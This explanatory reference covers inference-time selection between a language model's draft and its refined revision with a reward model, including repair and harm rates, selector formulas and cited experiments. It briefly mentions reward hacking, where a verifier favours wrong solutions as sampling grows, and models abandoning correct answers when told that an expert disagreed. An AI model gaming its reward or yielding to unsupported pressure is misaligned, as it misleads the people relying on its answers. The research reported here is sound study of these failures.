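# Choosing between a model's output and a refined version of it with a reward model

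## The three models and the choice between two outputs

A language model usually writes its answer in a single pass, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Choosing between an output and a refined version of it adds two steps. First, a second model, or the same model with a different prompt, rewrites the answer. Then a reward model gives each version a numerical score for quality, and the user gets the one with the higher score. All of this happens at inference time, when people are using a finished model, and the model's weights (the numbers set by training) don't change.

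The choice matters because refining an output fixes some mistakes and introduces others. A system that always returns the refined version accepts the new mistakes along with the fixes.

### A word problem and the basic algorithm

Mrs. Wilsborough has saved 500 dollars. She buys two VIP concert tickets at 100 dollars each and three regular tickets at 50 dollars each. How much of her savings does she have left? *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows a short program that a language model wrote to solve this problem. The first line computes 200 dollars for the VIP tickets, the second computes 150 dollars for the regular tickets, and the third adds the two, so the program prints 350, the amount she spent. A second model, trained to correct such programs, kept the first two lines and changed the third to 500 − 200 − 150. The new program prints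 150, the right answer.

Suppose a reward model gives the first program 0.15 and the second 0.90 (the scores are invented). The system returns the second program. If the correction had broken a correct program, a good reward model would have scored the corrected version lower than the original, and the system would have returned the original.

Written out for an input $x$, the procedure runs as follows.

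1. Sample a draft from the generator: $y_0 \sim g(\cdot \mid x)$.
2. If there is a critic, obtain a critique of the draft: $z \sim h(\cdot \mid x, y_0)$.
3. Sample a revision from the refiner: $y_1 \sim r(\cdot \mid x, y_0, z)$.
4. Compute the two scores $v(x, y_0)$ and $v(x, y_1)$ with the reward model.
5. Return $y_1$ if its score is higher, and otherwise return $y_0$.

The procedure needs three models, though one model can fill several of these roles. The generator writes the draft, the refiner writes a revision from the input and the draft, and the reward model only scores outputs. An optional critic can comment on the draft or mark where an error is, and the refiner takes this as extra input. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) call the first three steps a refinement algorithm in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of inference-time methods. Our concern here is steps 4 and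 5, which are added to that algorithm.

Researchers often call the generator the "base model", which can mislead. Here the term means only the model that produces the initial output, but elsewhere it usually means a model that has been pretrained on raw text and not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), for example, lists ChatGPT and GPT-4 as base models, though both had already undergone considerable fine-tuning.

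*Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (2026) applies the same rule to the actions of a simulated body instead of to text. The refiner adjusts an action by taking a few steps of gradient ascent on the return predicted by a learned world model. The controller then executes the candidate with the highest predicted return, which may be the original, unrefined action.

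### How a reward model gets its scores

Most reward models are language models with a small change at the end. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from a model that they had fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts and added a linear head, a final layer that outputs one number. Hired labelers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The released dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. To turn choices into scores, the method assumes that the probability of preferring summary $y_w$ to summary $y_l$ depends on the gap between their scores:

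$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(v(x,y_w) - v(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimizing

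$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(v(x,y_w) - v(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the pairs of winners $y_w$ and losers $y_l$.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score for a given post doesn't change it, and a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own. Stiennon and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. The choice of zero doesn't affect the comparison between a draft and its revision, because both answer the same input and only the difference in their scores matters. A more serious limit is that a reward model trained this way learns from noisy judgments of preference. On a sample of comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the labelers 77% of the time.

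Where answers are right or wrong, training can use correctness labels instead. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, the collection of 8,500 school-level problems behind the ticket example, and a method that many later systems follow. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a generator for only two passes over the training problems, because with more training its solutions became too alike. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. Then they trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the usual loss for this kind of training as binary cross-entropy, $-c\log v - (1-c)\log(1-v)$, where $c$ is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. Cobbe and colleagues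 used squared error and found that it made almost no difference.

A score from this recipe estimates the probability that a solution is correct, so in principle a score of 0.5 means the same on every problem. The recipe's weakness is that it marks a solution as correct whenever the final number is right, even if the reasoning is bad, so the verifier learns from bad reasoning as though it were sound.

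The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues and the summary scorer of Stiennon and colleagues are both outcome reward models, which give one score to a finished output. A process reward model scores every step. On the ticket program, it should give high scores to the first two lines and a low score to the third, which also locates the mistake. Comparing two outputs then requires reducing each output's step scores to one number, such as their product or minimum. *ATLAS* (2026) uses both types of model. It reranks answers to text problems with Skywork-Reward-V2, which gives one score per response, and answers to problems with images with VisualPRM, which aggregates scores over steps.

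There is decent evidence that step scores select better in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on identical solutions with different labels, and had each pick one solution out of 500. The models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of training data. A larger process reward model, instead of human annotators, supplied the labels, so the comparison shows the value of good step labels more clearly than it shows what labels people could supply affordably.

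The names describe how a model scores, which may differ from how its training data was labeled. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) makes explicit that a process reward model does not have to be trained on step-by-step labels. One common workaround, which Pan and colleagues trace through several systems, samples many ways of finishing a solution from each step and labels that step with the share that reach the right answer.

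A judge is a language model that evaluates in writing. In the template printed in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the model receives a question and two answers, A and B, and must briefly summarize its reasons before giving a verdict. Such a judge doesn't need to produce a score. If the draft is A and the revision is B, the verdict replaces steps 4 and 5 of the algorithm. The written reasons make a bad verdict easier to diagnose than a score of 0.15 would, but Pan and colleagues note two known biases. Judges can favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, and they can favor text they wrote themselves, which is a problem when one model serves as generator, refiner and judge.

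In practice, a language model prompted to act as an outcome reward model can also check the intermediate steps in its own reasoning before it grades the answer, much as a process reward model does. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) strengthens this behavior with a training reward that depends only on whether the final grade was correct.

### How the choice differs from best-of-n

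The standard way to use a reward model at inference time is best-of-n: draw $n$ outputs independently from the generator and return the one that scores highest,

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} v(x, y_i), \qquad y_1, \dots, y_n \sim g(\cdot \mid x).$$

Choosing between a draft and a revision looks like best-of-n with $n = 2$. The difference lies in where the second candidate comes from. In best-of-2 it is another throw of the same dice. A revision depends on the draft, and it follows a distribution of its own, which one gets by averaging over all the drafts the generator might have written:

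$$p(y_1 \mid x) = \sum_{y_0} g(y_0 \mid x)\, r(y_1 \mid x, y_0).$$

The refined version's dependence on the draft can help or hurt. The refiner of the ticket program could keep two good lines and repair one, while a fresh sample would have had to get all three right again. But a refiner can also repeat the draft's misreading of the problem, and then the reward model has to choose between two outputs with the same mistake.

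The change of distribution matters just as much. Best-of-n can only return something that the generator would sometimes have written anyway. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ between the outputs of best-of-n and those of the generator. For $n = 2$ this is only about 0.19. No such bound holds for a refiner, which may produce an answer that the generator would almost never have reached, especially when it has new information. The survey by Welleck and colleagues gives the example of a compiler's error message, which a refiner can use to change the program but best-of-n can use only to choose between programs. The reward model may therefore have to score text unlike anything in its training data. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers entirely on samples from the generator, so a revision by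 some other model would have been unlike the text they were trained on.

A system can combine sampling with refinement. *Unilaw-R1* (2025), a system for legal reasoning, samples several chains of reasoning, revises those that score below a threshold, and pools $k$ initial chains with their $k$ refined counterparts. An outcome reward model then keeps the best $k$ of the $2k$. When $k = 1$ and the draft scores below the threshold, this is the basic algorithm.

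### Where the parts came from

Reranking is the oldest part. The survey by Welleck and colleagues traces it to work on parsing and speech recognition around 2000, when a model that needed little compute proposed a list of candidates and another that used more information reordered it. Cobbe and colleagues applied reranking to reasoning with large language models. Their verifier picked the best of 100 solutions, which let a generator with 6 billion parameters slightly outperform a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then fell, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, an early case of reward hacking.

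The direct choice between an output and its corrected version first appeared in machine translation. Translation agencies wanted software to correct the recurring errors of translation engines, but such software tended to over-correct, replacing words that were already right. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (Chatterjee, 2019) describes three ways to use a quality estimator, a model that predicts how good a translation is, against this problem. It can be used to decide beforehand whether to correct at all, to mark words that the correcting model should leave alone, or to compare the raw translation with the corrected one and keep the better. Chatterjee calls the estimator in this last role a selector, and it follows the procedure described above under different terminology.

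Trained refiners for language models came next. Welleck and colleagues collected many outputs for each input, paired worse outputs with similar but better ones, and trained a corrector to turn the first into the second. Their small generator, with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 8.57% of GSM8K problems. Applying the corrector to every draft raised this to 21.26%, and applying it only to wrong drafts, which requires the answer key, raised it to 24.22%. The three-point difference arises because the corrector made about a third of the correct drafts wrong. A perfect selector would have kept those drafts unchanged.

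A few months later, Madaan and colleagues dropped the training. In Self-Refine, a single model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, with a different prompt for each step and for up to four rounds. The average gain over seven tasks was about 20 percentage points. In evaluations by people or automatic measures, GPT-4's refined dialogue responses won 74.6% of the time, against 25.4% for the originals. Its score in mathematics barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The model could not find its own errors, and ChatGPT's comment on 94% of the solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

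By default, Self-Refine returns the last revision, and no separate model checks whether it improved on the draft. Some newer systems also do this, including one variant of the agent in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), in which a model with frozen weights writes a draft, receives a critique and always returns its second attempt. *GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an outcome reward model to choose among the draft and two revisions of it.

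### Why select at inference time, and what it costs

The simplest reason not to retrain the original model is lack of access. Many of the agencies in Chatterjee's account bought their translations from Google or Bing and could not retrain those systems. Anyone who rents a language model through an interface is in the same position, and even an owner may find a very large model too expensive to retrain for each new task. A refiner and a reward model can be added without changing the original model. They can also be small. The corrector of Welleck and colleagues improved generators much larger than itself, and Cobbe and colleagues got better results from a large generator with a small verifier than from a small generator with a large verifier.

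Retraining costs a great deal once, while selection costs something on every query. The table counts the model calls.

| Procedure | Texts to generate | Scores to compute | Generations that must wait for one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Draft and revision | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Draft, written critique and revision | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Best-of-n | n | n | 1 |
| Self-Refine with k revisions | 1 + 2k | 0 | 1 + 2k |

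Most of the cost comes from generating text. An ordinary reward model reads a finished text in one pass and generates none, whereas a judge that gives reasons has to generate them. In the *ATLAS* experiments, the reward models ran on local machines and added nothing to the fees for the rented generator. Refinement also makes prompts longer, because the refiner has to read the draft and any critique, and Self-Refine keeps every earlier draft and comment in the prompt.

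Refinement also adds waiting time, because a revision cannot start until the draft is complete. The samples in best-of-n can run in parallel, so with enough hardware 100 of them take little longer than one. For a chatbot, waiting for a revision may add a few seconds, but for a controller the delay can rule the method out. The action refinement for the simulated body still does not run in real time, even though all the computation of a control step is bundled into a single operation on the graphics processor.

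## Estimate what the choice can gain from repairs and harms

The extra model calls and delay are worthwhile only if the refiner fixes enough drafts and the reward model blocks enough of the harmful revisions. Most reports of refinement give accuracy before and after, which is not enough to check either condition. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical refiners that each raise accuracy by 3 points. Refiner X repairs 3% of drafts and harms none, so the system should accept every revision, and a reward model could only lower accuracy. Refiner Y repairs 13% of drafts and harms 10%, meaning that those drafts were right before the revision and wrong after it. A perfect reward model would block all of these harmful revisions and raise the gain from 3 points to 13.

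### Four outcomes behind one average

When an output is simply right or wrong, a draft and its revision can both be right, both be wrong, or differ because the revision repairs a wrong draft or harms a right one. Let $A$ be the percentage of drafts that are right, and let $r$ and $h$ be the percentages of all items where the revision is a repair and a harm, respectively.

| Outcome | Draft | Revision | Share of all items | Better choice |
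|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | right | right | A − h | either |
| Repair | wrong | right | r | revision |
| Harm | right | wrong | h | draft |
| Wrong stays wrong | wrong | wrong | 100 − A − r | either |

The change in average accuracy is $r - h$, so very different repair and harm rates can produce the same change. Refiners X and Y are invented, but Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found both patterns in a single model. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer, then reconsider its answer with no outside help. On logic puzzles where a proposed solution is easy to check, it repaired 17.9% of its answers and harmed none. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, it repaired 12.75% and harmed 13.25%, so accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. A perfect choice between the two answers would have scored 47.75%,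 so dropping the revision step because of the half-point loss would give up a possible gain of 12.75 points.

### The accuracy of a selector

Suppose the selector accepts a share $a$ of the repairs and a share $b$ of the harms. It starts from the $A$ percent of drafts that are right. Every accepted repair adds a right answer, and every accepted harm removes one. On all other items the two versions are both right or both wrong, so it makes no difference which one the system returns. The accuracy after selection is therefore

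$$S = A + a\,r - b\,h.$$

Always keeping the draft means $a = b = 0$ and gives $A$. Always revising means $a = b = 1$ and gives $A + r - h$. The oracle accepts every repair and no harm, which gives $A + r$.

Selection beats always keeping when $a\,r > b\,h$. For the comparison with always revising, subtract:

$$S - (A + r - h) = (1-b)\,h - (1-a)\,r.$$

Selection wins here when the harms it blocks outnumber the repairs it blocks, that is, when $(1-b)\,h > (1-a)\,r$.

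A useful selector has to beat the better of the two fixed policies. The oracle's accuracy is $h$ higher than that of always revising, which is the better policy when repairs outnumber harms, and $r$ higher than that of always keeping, which is better when harms outnumber repairs. The oracle gap, the most that any selector can add to the better fixed policy, is therefore the smaller of $r$ and $h$. A reward model that accepts repairs and harms at the same rate ($a = b$) adds nothing, because its accuracy lies between those of the two fixed policies.

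Published figures sometimes give enough information to calculate the rates. For the trained corrector of Welleck and colleagues, correcting only the wrong drafts raises accuracy by $r = 15.65$, and correcting the right ones too loses $h = 2.96$ of that gain. A reward model could therefore have added at most 2.96 to the accuracy of always revising.

The same estimate applies to a second independent draw from the generator. If the generator answers a given question correctly with probability $p$, the second draw repairs the first with probability $(1-p)\,p$ and harms it with probability $p\,(1-p)$. These probabilities are equal, so always taking the second draw gains nothing on average, but any selector with $a > b$ gains something. Selecting between two independent draws is called best-of-2, and it is the natural baseline for a refiner.

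The formula can also reverse the ranking of two refiners. In *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026), two models reviewed the same 1,000 drafts, of which 786 were right. Each model on its own answered 803 of the questions correctly. As a reviewer, GPT-5.4-mini made 93 repairs and 66 harms and ended at 813, while Haiku-4-5 made 98 repairs and 122 harms and ended at 762. Without a selector, GPT-5.4-mini is clearly the better refiner, which the equal solo scores did not predict. With an oracle, Haiku-4-5 would win by 884 to 879. With a reward model that accepted every repair, Haiku-4-5 would stay ahead only if the reward model let through fewer than 9% of each model's harms.

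For outputs that people grade on a scale, such as summaries, the same reasoning applies with a quality score $q$ in place of right and wrong. The gain over keeping the draft is the average of $q(y_1) - q(y_0)$ over the accepted revisions, multiplied by the share of revisions accepted.

### Why a better generator makes revision riskier

A refiner can repair only wrong drafts and harm only right ones. Suppose a refiner fixes 20% of wrong drafts and spoils 5% of right ones. With a generator that is 50% accurate, $r$ is 10 and $h$ is 2.5, so always revising gains 7.5 points. With the same refiner and a generator that is 90% accurate, $r$ falls to 2 and $h$ rises to 4.5, so always revising loses 2.5 points.

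With $A$ written as a fraction, always revising breaks even when the share of wrong drafts the refiner fixes is $A/(1-A)$ times the share of right drafts it spoils. At 90% accuracy the ratio is nine. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested models against this threshold on 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law. Each model answered from an excerpt of evidence, then was told, without reasons, that another assistant specializing in the field had reached the opposite answer. All five models in the main test lost accuracy, by between 1.9 and 16.1 points. They changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but not by enough. Most of the proprietary models had ratios between 1.1 and 2.9 and needed roughly 5 to 9 to break even. Only Claude Opus 4.8, which took a smaller test of 250 questions, passed its threshold.

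An unsupported contradiction is an unusually poor reason to revise an answer, so these losses are weak evidence about refiners that receive good feedback. The arithmetic still applies to any refiner. Repair and harm rates measured on an old generator's outputs will be wrong for a stronger generator.

### A worked case with retrieved evidence

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues measured all the quantities in the formula. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, first answered 25,870 factual questions from memory. A search system then fetched five Wikipedia passages for each question, and the same model used them to revise its answer, with instructions to keep the draft unless the evidence clearly supported a different answer. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded both answers against a list of accepted answers.

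For the selector, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of the small model to predict from the question, the draft and the passages whether revision would lead to a repair, a harm or neither. The system revised the draft when the predicted probability of repair exceeded that of harm by more than a threshold, which the researchers had set on separate questions.

They tried three ways of finding passages: dense passage retrieval (DPR), which matches questions and passages by learned vectors; BM25, which matches words; and BM25 followed by MonoT5, a model that reorders the results. With DPR, the formula gives

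$$47.38 + 0.960 \times 9.32 - 0.464 \times 3.05 = 54.91.$$

| Retrieval | A | r | h | a | b | Always revise | Selector | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 47.38 | 9.32 | 3.05 | 0.960 | 0.464 | 53.65 | 54.91 | 56.70 |
| BM25 | 47.38 | 10.58 | 3.33 | 0.946 | 0.430 | 54.63 | 55.96 | 57.96 |
| BM25, then MonoT5 | 47.38 | 13.42 | 3.06 | 0.940 | 0.380 | 57.75 | 58.84 | 60.81 |

Nearly all of the improvement over the draft comes from the revision itself. With DPR, selection adds 1.26 points to always revising, about 41% of what an oracle selector would add. Of the remaining 1.79 points, 1.42 were lost to harms that the selector accepted and 0.37 to repairs that it rejected. Better retrieval produced more repairs but hardly changed the harms, so the most that selection could add stayed at about 3 points.

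The gain from a selector varies across other models. GPT-OSS-20B harmed 1.24% to 1.64% of its drafts, and the same kind of selector gained less than 0.2 points over always revising. OLMo 3 7B harmed 3.07% to 4.46%, and the selector gained 1.24 to 2.74 points. If a refiner seems to harm few drafts, it is worth measuring $h$ before adding a reward model.

### Draft confidence is only part of the answer

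The effect of revising a draft depends on the refiner as well as on whether the draft is right, because the refiner may fail to repair a wrong draft or may leave a right one unharmed. Revising only the drafts that look wrong ignores this. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a second selector on the same inputs, with the same model and training budget, to predict only whether the draft was right. With DPR, this selector reached 54.23% and let through 74% of the harms, while the selector trained on the effect of revision reached 54.91% and let through 46%. With the other two retrieval methods, the advantage of predicting the effect of revision shrank to 0.23 and 0.33 points and was not statistically significant across training runs. Predicting the effect of revision is better, but predicting whether the draft is right already achieves much of the gain.

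Asking the generator whether its draft was correct improved on always revising by only 0.03 to 0.09 points. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a model's initial confidence was also a weak predictor of harmful changes of answer, with a median AUROC of about 0.62. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

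A selector also needs the evidence passages as input. When Kashani Motlagh and colleagues retrained their selector with the passages masked, its gain over always revising fell from 1.10–1.33 points to about 0.2.

### A fresh answer can be the better alternative

The refiner can also write a fresh answer instead of revising the draft. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also had Llama answer from the question and the DPR passages without seeing its draft. These fresh answers were right 49.12% of the time, compared with 53.65% for the revisions. Yet the same selector reached 57.08% when choosing between the draft and the fresh answer, and 55.03% when choosing between the draft and the revision.

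The formula shows how a less accurate answer can be the better candidate. No selector's accuracy can exceed $A + r$, so the fresh answers must have repaired at least $57.08 - 47.38 = 9.70$ percent of the drafts. Their net gain over the drafts was only 1.74 points, so their harm rate must have been at least 7.96%, more than twice that of the revisions. The fresh answers and the drafts were wrong on different questions, which a selector can exploit. Adding the revision as a third option brought no significant gain. For OLMo, the fresh answer's advantage was even larger, between 4.0 and 4.6 points.

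Changing the refiner's instructions produced a milder version of the effect. A neutral prompt, without the bias toward keeping the draft, lowered the accuracy of DPR revisions from 53.65% to 52.74% but raised the oracle's accuracy from 56.70% to 57.22%. Tuning a refiner for average accuracy can therefore lose repairs that a good selector would have used.

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, show why one should test the refiner without the draft before crediting its gains to repairs. GPT-4o-mini answered 33.3% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Gemini Flash reached 87.4% when it reviewed those drafts and 89.9% without them, so its improvement on the drafts is not evidence that it repaired them. In programming, weak drafts led to worse results than an empty template in their place. Strong drafts did help weaker reviewers, so refiners sometimes use what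 they read. A fair comparison must also use the same amount of compute for revising and for answering from scratch.

### What a reward model could see that the selector could not

The selector in *Return or Revise?* decides before the revision exists. This saves money because the refiner runs on only some questions (38.8% with DPR). Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls this kind of selector a gate, and calls a rule that chooses once both answers exist an acceptance policy. A reward model that scores the draft and the revision is an acceptance policy, so it has more information to choose with but doesn't save money on refiner calls.

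Seeing the revision should help mainly with harms. For example, when asked who wrote the screenplay of *The Terminal*, Llama correctly answered Sacha Gervasi, but the search returned passages about *The Terminator* and the refiner changed the answer to William Wisher Jr. A gate has to predict how the refiner will use such passages, while a reward model can check the new name against the question. If the reward model accepted as many repairs as the DPR selector and half as many harms, accuracy would rise from 54.91% to 55.62%. The ceiling would stay at 56.70%, because seeing the revision doesn't change which answers are available.

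Kashani Motlagh and colleagues did not test a real reward model, so we don't know how much of this one would achieve. In 86% of the DPR harms, the wrong new answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved passages, so a reward model that mostly checks whether the evidence contains the answer would accept those answers. Selectors that predicted the correctness of the draft and of the revision separately did slightly better, by 0.13 points on average, than selectors that predicted repair, harm or neither. Scoring each version on its own and comparing the scores, as a reward model does, therefore seems to work at least as well.

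### Self-correction across 29 models

*Return or Revise?* covers short factual answers that a model can revise using new evidence. Zhang studied the harder case where a model revises its answer with no new information, using 29 open-weight models and three benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (math word problems) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Not every model was tested on every benchmark, so there were 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Always revising lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

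The counts behind these averages vary widely. Llama-3.1-8B repaired 381 answers on GSM8K and harmed 44, a gain of 25.5 points, although those 44 were 19% of its originally right answers. Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 answers on BoolQ but harmed 159, so its accuracy fell.

Zhang then trained gates on features of the first answer, such as its confidence and format. The gates' results show why a selector has to be compared with both fixed policies, always keeping the first answer and always using the refined one.

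| Model and benchmark | Always keep | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.44 | 42.99 | 43.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.83 | 72.32 | 86.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.61 | 77.78 | 71.28 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.06 | 83.70 | 56.06 |

The gate for Llama-3.1-8B scores 26 points higher than the draft alone, but all except 0.6 of those points come from revision. The gate for the DeepSeek model also beats the draft, but it blocks so many repairs that always revising scores 6.5 points higher than the gate. The gate beat both fixed policies in 19 of 25 cases on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause.

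These figures are better evidence about repairs and harms than about gates. Zhang could recompute only two of the 82 combinations from item-level records, and could not confirm that every gate was tested on questions absent from its training data. The starting accuracies on GSM8K are also suspiciously low for school-level problems. Strict answer formats and short length limits may have caused some of the errors, so some "repairs" may just be answers that were in the right format the second time.

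Zhang also weights each harm by $\lambda$ for cases where a harm matters more than a repair, so the gain over keeping the draft becomes $a\,r - \lambda\,b\,h$. At $\lambda = 3$, always revising with DPR would gain almost nothing ($9.32 - 9.15 = 0.17$), while the selector would still gain 4.7.

### Measuring the rates on a labeled sample

The measurement takes five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of the inputs that the system will serve, and produce a draft and a revision for each with the final prompts and settings.
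2. Set aside the pairs in which both versions give the same answer. They can be neither repairs nor harms.
3. Grade both answers in the remaining pairs, without telling the grader which is the draft.
4. Count the repairs and harms, and divide each count by the size of the whole sample to get $r$ and $h$.
5. Score those repairs and harms with the reward model, and count how many of each it accepts to get $a$ and $b$. Any threshold or margin has to come from different data.

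Step 2 can save much of the labeling. In Bui and Mai's multiple-choice data, the draft and all three reviewers agreed on 351 to 433 of 700 questions, depending on which model wrote the draft. But the pairs set aside still matter for $A$. In another of their tests, two ways of reporting electricity forecasts differed on 5 of 48 reports, and checking those five was enough to prove that the two methods tied. Checking the other 43 showed that both methods made the same error in 35 of them.

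Grading mistakes particularly distort the count of harms. A second automated judge used by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues confirmed only about 86% of the harms the first had found, so every apparent harm is worth checking again. Chance also adds noise, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes flip between right and wrong. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) therefore evaluates each version twice and counts only repairs and regressions where both results agree. This is the right way to measure whether a refiner truly fixes answers, but single-run counts are the right ones for predicting a selector's accuracy, since a lucky repair is still a right answer.

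The sample size depends on $r$ and $h$ separately. With the rates written as fractions, the number of items that gives an 80% chance of detecting a net change at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{r + h - (r-h)^2}{(r-h)^2}.$$

Refiner X from the start of this section, with 3% repairs and no harms, needs about 250 items. Refiner Y has the same net gain but needs about 2,000, because its repairs and harms largely cancel and the difference is noisy. In the human check in *Return or Revise?*, an annotator found 8.5% repairs and 5.7% harms on 470 pairs. The 95% interval for the net gain ran from −0.6 to 6.1 points, which includes zero, so the check did not show that revision helped.

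The formula also works for testing a selector against always revising, with blocked harms, $(1-b)\,h$, in place of $r$ and blocked repairs, $(1-a)\,r$, in place of $h$. At the DPR rates, this test takes about 1,000 questions. Estimating $b$ takes more, because only the questions where revision does harm can be used. An estimate within 10 percentage points requires nearly 100 harms, which at a harm rate of 3.05% means drafting and revising answers to more than 3,000 questions.

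## Produce the revision with a refiner and a critic

Selection can't raise accuracy above $A + r$, and for a given generator only a better refinement step can raise that limit. The step's designer has to choose which model refines the draft, what that model receives besides the input and the draft, and how much of the draft it may change.

### Which model refines

The simplest refiner is the generator itself with a different prompt, but without new information it often does more harm than good. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, ran Self-Refine on three small open models and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. The average fell from 43.55% to 38.35% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 24.71% to 8.64% for Llama-3.1-8B, and barely changed for Qwen2.5-3B. Models that write long chains of reasoning frequently revise their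 own work, but Han and colleagues found that over 90% of these revisions did not change whether the answer was correct.

A stronger model makes a better refiner, partly because it is better at following critiques. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had smaller and larger models revise the same texts using the same critiques. The larger models followed the critiques more closely and improved the texts more. When they kept the same refiner and used a larger critic, a judge rated the critiques higher, but the revisions hardly improved on average. If only one of the two models can be large, these results favor making it the refiner. Its answer from scratch should then be a candidate too, since Ning and colleagues found that a strong reviewer can do better without the draft.

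For a Stanford course project, students implemented the same choice between two candidates that this reference describes, and compared self-refinement with refinement by a teacher model. Because their report is coursework, it is more useful as an example of the design than as evidence for either refiner.

A small model trained to correct answers, like the one from Welleck and colleagues, can be more practical than either, especially when the original answers come from a model accessed through an API. Aligner, a corrector from 2024, learns from triples of a question, an answer and a better version of that answer.

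### What the refiner reads and how much it may change

A refiner that reads only the input and the draft has to work out whether there is an error, and where, before it can fix anything. Extra input can reduce this work. A marker in front of the first faulty step shows where the error is. A written critique can also explain the error and suggest a fix. A failed unit test, a compiler's error message or a retrieved passage adds facts that the refiner may not have had. Havrilla and colleagues note that successful refinements on hard reasoning tasks have often depended on such outside feedback.

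Designs also differ in how closely the revision has to follow the draft. Some refiners must keep every step before the marked error, while others may rewrite everything. *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, shows the refiner the draft and a critique but has it write the whole analysis again. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) withholds the draft. Its refiner works from only the task and the critique, so it can't copy the draft's mistakes.

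Giving the refiner more freedom tends to make it fix more outputs but also damage more, as happened with the neutral prompt of Kashani Motlagh and colleagues. A system that always returns the revision should therefore use a cautious refiner, while a system with a good reward model can use a bolder one.

### When, where and how to refine

GLoRe (Havrilla et al., 2024) is a detailed example of refinement followed by selection. An outcome reward model determines when to refine, a stepwise reward model locates the first error, and a refiner generates a correction. All the training data came from the generator's own attempts at problems with known answers, without human annotation or a stronger model.

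The generators were Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which the researchers first improved by expert iteration. They sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, kept the ones with the right final answer, fine-tuned the pretrained model on those solutions, and repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. The larger model went from 48% to 53% on GSM8K, so the refiners had to fix errors that remained after this training.

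### Why outcome scores are too pessimistic about single steps

An outcome reward model can also score an unfinished solution. Havrilla and colleagues trained theirs to predict, after every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer, and the label for each step was simply the outcome of the whole solution. After steps $s_1, \dots, s_i$, the model therefore estimates

$$V^{g}(x, s_{1:i}) = P(\text{right final answer} \mid x, s_{1:i}, \text{ with generator } g \text{ writing the rest}).$$

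In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the value function of $g$. It measures how likely the generator is to reach a correct answer, which can be low even when every step so far is correct. If the generator usually fails at division, a problem that needs division gets a low score before the solution begins. A rule that labels the first step scoring 0.5 or less as the error will then mislabel a valid step.

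The stepwise reward model learns from different labels. The generator writes 8 continuations from each step of a sampled solution. The step counts as right if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and wrong otherwise. These labels are meant to approximate the value function of an ideal solver, which is 1 after any valid series of steps and 0 once an error has ruled out the right answer.

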